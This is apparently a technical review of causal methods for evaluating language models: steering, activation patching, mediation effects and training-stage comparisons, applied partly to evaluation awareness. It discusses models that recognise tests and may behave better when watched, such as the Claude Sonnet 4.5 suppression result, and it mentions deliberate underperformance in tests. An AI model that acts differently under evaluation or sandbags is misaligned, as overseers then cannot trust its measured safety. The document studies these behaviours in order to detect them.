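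They conclude that current methods cannot distinguish the two explanations in this way. That is reasonable, since an evaluator who had tried only the scheming features might have taken the result as evidence of scheming. The result isn't evidence for sycophancy either, because both groups might contain a general signal about being judged, or the model might react similarly to many features. Steering with unrelated features of equal strength would help to tell these possibilities apart. It is also uncertain whether the groups' names are accurate, because each group came from only five prompts written by another language model.

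A direction that reliably separates tests from ordinary use may still have no influence on whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests. To find out, an evaluator has to steer along that direction, compare the change in accuracy with the change from steering along random directions, and measure accuracy when the model has no reason to hold back. If accuracy doesn't change, the evaluator also has to show that the steering was strong enough to change something else.

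### Steering in a developer's own tests

Developers use steering to find out whether a model's good results in safety tests depend on the model recognising the tests. Baek and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model showed almost no misaligned behaviour in evaluations, but Anthropic's internal analyses found that it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed activations related to that awareness, misbehaviour increased. Baek and colleagues think this suggests that the improvement came from situational awareness rather than genuine alignment.

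Steering can reveal an effect of awareness that the model never writes down, so counting mentions of a test in its reasoning would not answer the same question. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

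Anthropic's result is a useful stress test whatever the mechanism, because it shows that the model's good behaviour depends on activations that someone can suppress. Baek and colleagues' conclusion also requires that those activations affect misbehaviour only through awareness. If the activations also restrain the model directly, as some VEA neurons in QwQ-32B may do, steering would make the model behave worse than it does in ordinary use.

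Preserving the refusal component can change the refusal rate that an evaluator reports. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 neurons, QwQ-32B refused 59.7% of SorryBench requests without intervention, 54.0% under the plain intervention and 57.3% with the refusal component preserved. The 54.0% is the better estimate of refusal without evaluation awareness if the refusal component is part of how awareness works, and the 57.3% is better if the component responds only to harm.

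## Dividing an effect among model components

Steering changes a feature that the evaluator has already chosen. To find out which parts of a model produce an effect, researchers usually use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. The component can be a whole layer or a smaller part, such as an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP block, which contains a layer's neurons and processes each token separately.

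Vig and colleagues used the method in 2020 to trace gender bias in language models. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two prompts, "The technician told the customer that she" and the same text ending in "he". The outcome compares the probability of "had completed the repair", where the pronoun refers to the technician, with that of "could pay with cash", where it refers to the customer. The evaluator runs the model on the "she" prompt but replaces one head's activation with the one from the "he" prompt. Any change in the outcome is that head's effect.

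In causal terms, the prompt is the treatment and each model component is a mediator between the prompt and the output. To study refusal, an evaluator could give the model the same harmful request with and without signs that it is a test.

### Four runs and two indirect effects

Let a be the original prompt, a′ the altered prompt and M(a) the component's activation on the original. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the model runs on a but the component has its activation from a′. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines four quantities from the two ordinary runs and the two patched ones.

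Suppose Y(a) = 10 and Y(a′) = 0, so the total effect of the prompt is 10. For one component, Y(a′, M(a)) = 2 and Y(a, M(a′)) = 3. For another component, which has a backup, the same two patched runs give 6 and 9.

| Quantity | Formula | First component | Component with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
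| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Interaction | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | 10 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 5 | 10 − 6 − 9 + 0 = −5 |

The total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction. The natural indirect effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect and the interaction.

To see where the interaction comes from, let m = 1 if the component has its original activation and b = 1 if the rest of the model reads the original prompt. The first component's four runs then fit

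Y = 2m + 3b + 5mb.

The last 5 points appear only when the component and the rest of the model both have their original values. The component's natural effect includes all 5 of these points, while its pure effect excludes them.

For the component with a backup, Y = 6m + 9b − 5mb. On its own, the component raises the outcome from 0 to 6. But replacing its activation in the original run lowers the outcome by only 1 point, because the backup makes up for most of the loss. An evaluator who measured only the natural effect would conclude that the component did almost nothing.

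In noising, researchers patch the run on the original prompt, and in denoising, they patch the run on the altered prompt. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a fall in performance after noising indicates that a component is necessary, and a recovery after denoising indicates that it is sufficient. Noising is more common, so published rankings of components usually include the interaction.

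Statisticians currently use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl's 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects uses it for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) follows Pearl and holds the treatment at its baseline value, while *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) holds it at the active value. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) calls the baseline version the "pure natural indirect effect". The reported natural indirect effect of the first component above could therefore be 2 or 7, and the reader needs the formula to know which.

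### Why every component has a bypass

An attention head reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. The same earlier information also reaches later layers through the stream itself and through the other heads in the layer. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the effect of the head's output depends on what else is in the stream.

The incoming stream is what Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a recanting witness, a variable that lies both on the path through a mediator and on a path around it. To isolate the path through the head, researchers would have to give the stream its value from the original prompt where it enters the head and its value from the altered prompt everywhere else. They cannot do this in studies of people. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that if an earlier mediator affects both a later one and the outcome, researchers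 cannot identify the natural effects through the later one from the data, even if they record both mediators.

An evaluator can create the impossible combination in a language model by patching, and so can compute all four quantities. The remaining problem is how to interpret an effect that arises jointly from the component and the paths that bypass it.

### Similar prompts make the interaction small

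Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C,

where C measures how sharply the outcome can curve as the residual stream moves between its values in the four runs. If the outcome changes along a flat plane, C is zero and the interaction disappears.

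Similar prompts make both changes small, and their product shrinks faster than either. If the altered prompt in the first example lowered m and b from 1 to 0.9 instead of to 0, the natural effect would be 0.70 and the pure effect 0.65. The interaction would fall from 5 to 0.05, or from 71% of the natural effect to about 7%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. Their tasks included indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and Greater-Than, in which the year the model gives for the end of an event has to be later than the year the event began.

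| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three different names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three different names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
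| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence that the choice of prompts matters, because both come from the same model and task. The low values for larger models suggest that conclusions from GPT-2 small may not apply to them.

Choosing very similar prompts can keep interactions small, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the two names change places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching gives little information about the heads that detect repetition. Four such heads drop out of the top 26 by natural effect, including one that ranks second when the altered prompt has no repeated name.

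Vig and colleagues found the two indirect effects nearly equal, so they assumed there was no interaction. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, which would keep the interaction small. But the two rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.603 on the gender-bias task in the 2026 comparison. Many heads may have effects so close to zero that even a small interaction reorders them.

Some benchmarks also make the problem look rarer than it is. These benchmarks are small transformers compiled from simple programs, which let researchers test methods against a known answer. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, interactions were essentially zero because the compiler keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream.

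### Important heads that look idle or harmful

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues attributed GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification (IOI) to a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. Name movers copy the correct name to the output. Other heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to that name. Backup name movers do more of the copying when the main ones are removed.

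Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated both effects for each head, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The outcome is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's (a logit is the score that determines a token's probability). L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Natural effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
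| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

L9H6 appears to be one of the most harmful heads in the model when judged by its natural effect, but its pure effect is the second largest, after L9H9's. L8H6 has the opposite pattern. Restoring it alone has no effect, because its output matters only when other heads also have their original activations.

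Switching from natural to pure effects replaces one set of errors with another. The top 26 heads in the natural ranking include all nine that detect repetition, but the top 26 in the pure ranking include only one.

The pure effect also varies so much across prompt pairs that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Why the shares need not sum to the total

Patching one component at a time does not generally show what share of an effect each component accounts for, such as 40% for one and 25% for another. If two components work in series and the outcome needs both, replacing either one removes the whole effect, so each appears to account for 100%. If either component is enough by itself, replacing only one leaves the effect unchanged, so each appears to account for 0%.

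For a set of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

joint effect = sum of the natural indirect effects + sum of the cross-interactions,

with one cross-interaction for every pair, every group of three and so on. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them.

Even a single interaction between two components can be substantial. In the Greater-Than task, replacing the output of one early MLP block in GPT-2 small lowers the outcome by 0.374, and replacing the next block's output lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects, because each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

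Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou applied to neurons in 2020, average each component's effect over every possible order of replacing the components, so the shares add up to the total effect. For the two MLP blocks, this splits the extra 0.216 equally and gives shares of 0.482 and 0.625. The equal split is a convention, and the experiment does not show that each block caused half of the extra 0.216.

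Cross-interactions can also make a larger intervention do less damage than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of groups of heads in GPT-2 small with those from the altered IOI prompt.

| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, replacing all the heads would lower the outcome by 6.19. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so the actual fall is even smaller than the fall from replacing the circuit alone. The other 118 heads push the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact but towards the wrong one when it is replaced, so replacing them too raises the outcome by 1.08. The same ordering appeared on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

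This creates a problem for studies of harmful output. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) patched layers, blocks and small groups of neurons in six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had a harmful and a harmless version, which differed by a few keywords. They inserted activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those in the harmless run.

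Ganguli and Moraffah found clear effects for late layers but not for individual neuron groups, and they conclude that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output. But the same result would appear if the effect were spread over thousands of neurons, or if neurons compensated for one another. Patching neurons jointly would help to distinguish these explanations. The outcome is also ambiguous, because a model should refuse the harmful prompt but not the harmless one. A layer that moves the output towards the harmless run may therefore be producing refusals rather than harmful output.

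Feng and colleagues' three-way split of refusal also depends on the parts adding up.

### Looking for backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding backup components. When they removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

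Their method measures each remaining head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It distinguished the eight backups from the other 133 heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.665, and the same measure taken only after removing the name movers reached 0.758.

The method needs 284 evaluations, two for each of the 141 candidates and two shared ones, whereas testing every pair of heads in the model would mean 10,296 combinations. But the evaluator must already know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

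Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the average rank correlation between a component's score and the amount of repair it provided was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The heads that the method selected had a larger effect than random heads in all eight other models tested, but they had a larger effect than a more demanding comparison group in only five.

The heads labelled "backup" don't all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers and measured how much the natural effect of each of the eight heads increased. The changes total 1.06, of which L11H2 and L10H2 account for 0.86. The effects of three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed, even though these heads interact negatively with the rest of the model. A head's interaction score is therefore not enough to identify which components it backs up.

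Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant until something fails. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, they gradually changed one or two core neurons that carried more than half of the effect. Their scale λ equals 1 at a neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. A later component's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

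contribution = c + γλ.

If c = 1 and γ = −3, for instance, the contribution is −2 normally, 1 at the halfway point and 4 when the core neuron has the opposite activation. The component opposes the correct answer in the intact model and supports it after the core neuron's signal disappears. It follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it looks like a backup switching on.

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had slopes distinguishable from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. L11H2 behaves similarly in the other study, where its effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24 when the name movers are replaced.

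Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for true and false, so negative slopes may be less common among other components.

The result matters for any study that removes components. Setting an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt each put it at a different point on the line. The three methods can therefore give different effects for the same component, and none of them sets it to a neutral "off" position.

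### Searching for sets of components

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to account for backup components without knowing the main components in advance. While patching one group of components, they hold some later ones at their values from the unpatched run, so those can't compensate for the patch. This resembles a controlled direct effect, except that the fixed values differ from prompt to prompt.

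In the IOI circuit, the ordinary natural effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which wrongly ranks the backups higher. Averaging the effect over different choices of which later components to hold fixed gave 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Testing every possible set would take too long, so they also built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It samples many groups of components, patches all the components in a group at once, and becomes more likely to select components from groups with large effects. The groups start large, to catch effects that appear only when several components are patched together, and shrink as training continues.

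They tested it on five tasks in each of three models. Each score below is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones. The highest possible score is 1.

| Method | Performance lost without the circuit | Performance kept by the circuit alone | Loss specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
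| Natural effect of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improved on patching one head at a time. The results in the top row are partly due to selection, because the researchers picked the highest-scoring settings for each task and measure. Holding all eligible later components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, but it made circuits more task-specific on Qwen3.

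Speed is a clearer advantage on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as separate patching.

Yan and colleagues search directly for the group of components with the largest joint effect. Their algorithm gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its activation comes from the altered prompt. It adjusts the numbers together by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps the group small.

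The table compares it with two simpler searches on WinoGender, a gender-bias dataset, in GPT-2 medium. A score of 0.2 means that patching raised the ratio of the anti-stereotypical to the stereotypical continuation's probability by 20%. At each step, the greedy search adds the head that most increases the group's joint effect.

| Search | 10% of heads | 40% of heads | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
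| Heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Gradient descent | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Choosing heads by their separate effects achieved 92% of the greedy search's result with 10% of the heads, but only 86% with 40% of them. Ignoring interactions therefore made the result only slightly worse for small groups of heads on this task. Gradient descent nearly matched the greedy search's result in less than a hundredth of the time.

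Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best group, though, and its settings need tuning. On Llama-3.2-1B, the 10% of heads with the largest separate effects scored 0.450 on WinoGender, compared with 0.366 for the group that gradient descent found. When Yan and colleagues let the algorithm choose among heads and individual neurons together, it selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. They had to treat each layer's neurons as one component to get a mixture, so which components appeared to matter depended partly on how they had divided up the model.

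## Estimating the effect of a training choice

Steering and patching alter a model that already exists. An evaluator may also want to know how an earlier training choice affected the model, such as adding code to its training data or ending with reinforcement learning. The treatment is then part of a training run, so each trained model counts as a single case, however many prompts it answers. Training models is expensive, and evaluators usually have to work with models that other people trained for their own reasons.

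The available designs differ in what they hold fixed:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across released models | The recorded features in the regression | Developer, filtering, release date and anything else unrecorded |
| Successive checkpoints of one model | Everything before the training stage | Everything the stage changes at once |
| Matched pairs | The parts of the recipe that both models share | Unrecorded parts of the recipe, and chance |
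| Randomised training runs | Everything except the treatment, on average | Chance, which more runs reduce |

### Regression across released models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a model's design predicts its scores on 12 benchmarks. It covers 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All are base models, which have not been fine-tuned after their main training.

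Some of the predictors described the architecture, such as the number of parameters and layers. Others described the training data, such as its size in tokens and its shares of web text, code and books. The rest described text that each model wrote without a prompt.

The main regression used decision trees, which can fit curves and thresholds. Liu and colleagues started with only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the prediction error most. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four benchmarks.

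| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | With the added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The added features reduced the error by 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. Models with more code in their training data did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of language and common sense, and a code share of 15–25% seemed to balance these effects. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to size mattered little.

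The improvement in prediction has very small p-values, but they come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. They show that the added features reliably help predict those models, but are weaker evidence that the features would help with models from new developers. Choosing features by how much they reduce the error also tends to exaggerate the improvement. And if the regression is fitted on some models in a family and then used to predict others in it, a feature can help merely because it identifies the family.

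### Why a good predictor may have no effect

Developers choose data, model size and filtering together. Suppose half of all developers filter their data carefully and use 20% code, while the other half don't filter carefully and use 5% code. Filtering raises a benchmark score by 6 points, and code has no effect. A regression of the score on the code share gives a slope of 6/15 = 0.4 points for each percentage point of code. The regression predicts the scores of new models from the same developers well, but a developer who raised the code share from 5% to 20% and changed nothing else would see no improvement in the score.

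Users' choice of model created the same problem in logged ratings. Recording the filtering wouldn't solve it in this example, because filtering and code always occur together.

Selective release can also create an association between architecture and score. Suppose models with conventional and unusual architectures both score 45 half the time and 55 the other half. If developers release every conventional model but only the unusual ones that score 55, the released conventional models average 50 and the released unusual ones average 55. Release is a collider because it depends on both architecture and score, so comparing only released models makes the unusual architecture look 5 points better even though architecture has no effect.

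Liu and colleagues tested for a related bias, in which noisy estimates attract attention because they happen to be large. After the correction, the estimated advantages of three popular architectural choices were only 1.5 to 3.4 points of accuracy. They acknowledge that the correction can't account for models that nobody released.

Shares of the training data must add up to 100%, so the share of code can't rise while all the other shares stay constant. The effect of more code therefore depends on what it replaces. More code may help a model if it replaces repetitive web pages, but may harm it if it replaces textbooks.

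### Features that come from the finished model

Many developers don't publish the composition of their training data, so Liu and colleagues estimated it by sampling 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model and having another language model sort them by type. The share of web-like text in the generated texts correlated at 0.92 with the actual share of web data in the training data, so it is a good stand-in when that share is unknown.

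The features of a model's writing result from its training, so they are post-treatment variables. For example, Liu and colleagues noticed that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as the Phi family, write more question words. If an evaluator wants to estimate the effect of synthetic data, controlling for question words could remove part of that effect from the estimate.

The coefficient of a feature such as web-like writing is hard to interpret as an effect. Web-like writing predicts lower scores on TruthfulQA, but instructing a model to write in a different style wouldn't change what it learned from the web. The feature is useful because it carries information about the training data, which a developer can change.

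### The Table 2 fallacy

The controls that suit one predictor in a regression usually don't suit the others, so it is a mistake to read every coefficient as an effect. Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table of a medical paper often lists all the coefficients together.

Suppose developers add reinforcement learning to 70% of large models and 20% of small ones. Let B = 1 for a large model and R = 1 for a model with reinforcement learning, and suppose that

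VEA rate in % = 2 + 1B + 6R.

A regression on B and R gives coefficients of 1 and 6. If size is the only confounder, 6 is the total effect of reinforcement learning. The coefficient of 1 is only part of the total effect of size, because large models are also more likely to get reinforcement learning, which mediates the rest. The average VEA rate is 2 + 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2% for large models and 2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2% for small models, so the total effect of size is 4 points.

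Confounding can also bias the two coefficients by different amounts. Suppose a developer's budget affects both model size and the VEA rate, but affects the choice of reinforcement learning only through size. Controlling for size then closes the back-door path from reinforcement learning to the VEA rate through the budget. The path from size to the VEA rate through the budget remains open, so only the coefficient of size is biased.

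An evaluator who wants both effects should therefore run two regressions, each with its own controls, and report one coefficient from each. The importance scores that Liu and colleagues computed also depend on which other features are in the regression. They show how each feature changes the regression's prediction, not how changing the feature would change a model.

### Models from the same family

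Models in one family share a developer, data and much of their code. If they also share the treatment, four of them provide much less information than four unrelated models would. With m models in each family and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the estimate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 92 models came from 23 families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, the variance of the estimate would be 3.4 times what ordinary regression reports. The correct standard error would therefore be 1.8 times the reported one, and the data would be as informative as 27 independent models. Clustered standard errors allow for this correlation, but they are unreliable with only a few families.

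Clustering corrects the standard error but leaves the estimate unchanged. To remove confounding by developer, an evaluator can add an indicator for each family, so that the regression compares models only within families. This adjusts for everything a family's models have in common, whether or not it was recorded.

The drawback is that the models in a family may also share the treatment. If a developer trains every size of model on the same mixture of data, that family provides no information about the effect of code. The estimate then depends on the few families whose mixture changed, often between generations, when the developer probably changed other things too. Removing most of the variation in the treatment can also amplify any remaining confounding.

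### Giving every model the same task training

Developers train some models much more than others on the kind of task in a benchmark. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test's own answers, but it can make one model look more capable than another when it has only had more training on similar tasks. Developers rarely publish enough detail for an evaluator to adjust for this difference.

In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt dealt with this through an intervention, giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

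This works only if the extra training continues until earlier practice no longer matters. For example, model A might score 50 without any practice and model B 55. Practice can add at most 12 points, and A has already gained 10 of them while B has gained none, so the released models score 60 and 55. If the evaluator trains both until they have gained all 12 points, they score 62 and 67, and B correctly ranks higher. If the extra training adds only half the points each model could still gain, both score 61.

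Earlier work found that rankings of models often differ substantially between related benchmarks, and that fine-tuning the models before testing them brings the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which doesn't need a training set for the task. With this method, rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks, became much more alike, and rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it, which already agreed, continued to agree.

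We'd expect closer agreement if uneven practice had distorted the original rankings. The agreement we see is only indirect evidence that the new rankings are right, because a model that learns unusually fast from extra training could gain an advantage on both benchmarks.

Whether to equalise practice depends on the treatment. An evaluator comparing two architectures should equalise it, because developers choose both the architecture and the amount of practice. But if the treatment is a developer's whole training recipe, practice is a mediator, and a user choosing between finished models has no reason to remove its effect.

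### Successive checkpoints of one model

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Comparing them avoids differences between developers altogether. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints after three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers;
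- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it earns rewards for answers that can be checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Feng and colleagues measured VEA at each checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version. On two sets of harmful requests, SorryBench and StrongREJECT, the VEA rate was similar after SFT and DPO but substantially higher after RLVR.

Comparing the model before and after RLVR gives better evidence of an effect than any regression across developers could. RLVR started from the DPO checkpoint, so that checkpoint shows how the model would have behaved if training had stopped there. Nothing that happened earlier can confound the comparison, because both versions share the same history up to that point. The comparison estimates the total effect of this RLVR stage on this model, given the stages before it.

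The comparison can't show which part of the RLVR stage was responsible, because RLVR brought a new kind of reward, new prompts and more training at the same time. Feng and colleagues suggest that models may learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward, with evaluation awareness as a by-product. That is possible, but the comparison would give the same result if the RLVR prompts simply resembled tests.

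The stage may also have made the model's reasoning longer, which would give it more opportunities to mention a test. If each 1,000 tokens of reasoning had a 5% chance of containing VEA, doubling the length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would raise the VEA rate from 9.8% to 18.5%. Length would then be a mediator, and this increase would be part of the stage's total effect. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model became more suspicious at any given point in its reasoning also needs the rate per 1,000 tokens.

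Feng and colleagues also found that the number of neurons strongly associated with VEA increased from SFT to RLVR. They warn against concluding that RLVR raises VEA through these neurons. The same training could have increased both VEA and the number of these neurons without one causing the other.

### A second comparison of the same stages

Heidari and colleagues compared OLMo 3 checkpoints at two sizes, using 3,000 answers from each to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They call the reasoning model that follows DPO "Think". The table shows the share of answers in which a judge found any sign of evaluation awareness.

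| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The larger model again shows a rise at the last stage, this time of 2.3 points. If the answers were independent, this would be about four standard errors. But there are three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and if those three always agreed, the rise would be only about 2.3 standard errors. That figure does not account for both checkpoints having answered the same prompts.

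In the smaller model, the last stage adds 0.7 points, which is only 1.7 standard errors even if the answers are independent. This is less than the 1.2-point fall at the DPO stage, so the smaller model provides little evidence that the last stage has a special effect.

The two studies also measured different things. Feng and colleagues counted only clear statements that the model might be in a test. Nearly all the positive answers in the table have the lowest positive score, given for weak or ambiguous signs, and these answers account for the whole rise in the larger model. The share with the highest score stayed at 0.13%.

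The jump from the base model to SFT appears at both sizes, but SFT also teaches a model to answer in a conversation and write out its reasoning. A model that doesn't yet reason in writing has little opportunity to mention a test, even if it recognises one.

Heidari and colleagues' internal measure did not change in the same way as the written one. The evaluation-awareness direction was almost identical across SFT, DPO and Think, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. The last stage may have made the larger model more likely to write about tests without changing how it represents them, although activations could also have moved further along the same direction.

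A developer can separate the effects of a stage's parts by training several branches from the same checkpoint. One branch could receive the usual RLVR, another the same prompts with a different reward, and a third the same reward with prompts that look nothing like tests. If VEA rose only in the branches with test-like prompts, the prompts would be the likely cause. All the branches need the same amount of training, or the comparison would include the effect of extra training.

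### Matched pairs

Where branches aren't available, an evaluator can look for released models that differ in one respect. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) formed such pairs from a collection of 1,697 image models. The pairs covered five contrasts, such as training with or without augmentation (random changes to the training images) and using a smaller or larger version of the same architecture.

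For each pair, they compared the embeddings that the two models computed for the same images. One measure was how accurately a simple linear classifier could identify the image from its embedding. The regression was

y = α + β × treated + family effects + dataset effects + error.

Each pair contributes one treated and one untreated row from the same family. If both rows also come from the same dataset, β is the average difference within pairs. Dropping the family and dataset effects from the regression would then leave β unchanged, so they only reduce unexplained variation. Matching replaces the controls used in a regression across unrelated models.

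Larger models and models trained with augmentation had embeddings that were easier to classify. Models trained on the larger version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had embeddings that were more varied but harder to classify. Pandolfo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the larger collection and the test images.

The paper describes the pairs as differing in a single factor, but whether they do depends on how finely we define a factor. The larger ImageNet has both more images and more categories. In the augmentation example, the treated model is labelled "augreg", for augmentation and regularisation. Regularisation is a separate set of techniques that reduce how much a model memorises its data, so the pair may differ in both.

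The standard errors are also probably too small, because they allow some observations to be noisier than others but treat all of them as independent. Some models must appear more than once on the same dataset, because the comparison of sizes has 7,260 observations and 1,697 models on four datasets give only 6,788 combinations. Clustering the standard errors by model family would account for both the repeated models and the similarities between related ones.

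An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can create a better matched pair from two copies of it. This is a natural way to study whether learning about evaluations changes how a model behaves in them. Feng and colleagues cite *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), by Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, among the evidence that such knowledge can increase refusals and measured safety.

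A test of this kind would fine-tune one copy of the model on documents about how evaluations work, and another on documents of similar length and style about something else. The second copy is needed because any fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses. If the first copy scored as safer without producing more written mentions of a test (VEA), those mentions could not explain the difference.

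A higher safety score could also mean that the first copy has become more cautious everywhere. To check, the evaluator can compare the copies on harmful requests that look like ordinary use. Suppose the first copy refuses 70% of test-like requests and 58% of ordinary-looking ones, while the second refuses 60% and 55%. The documents raised refusals by 10 points on test-like requests and 3 points on ordinary-looking ones, so 7 of the 10 points are specific to tests.

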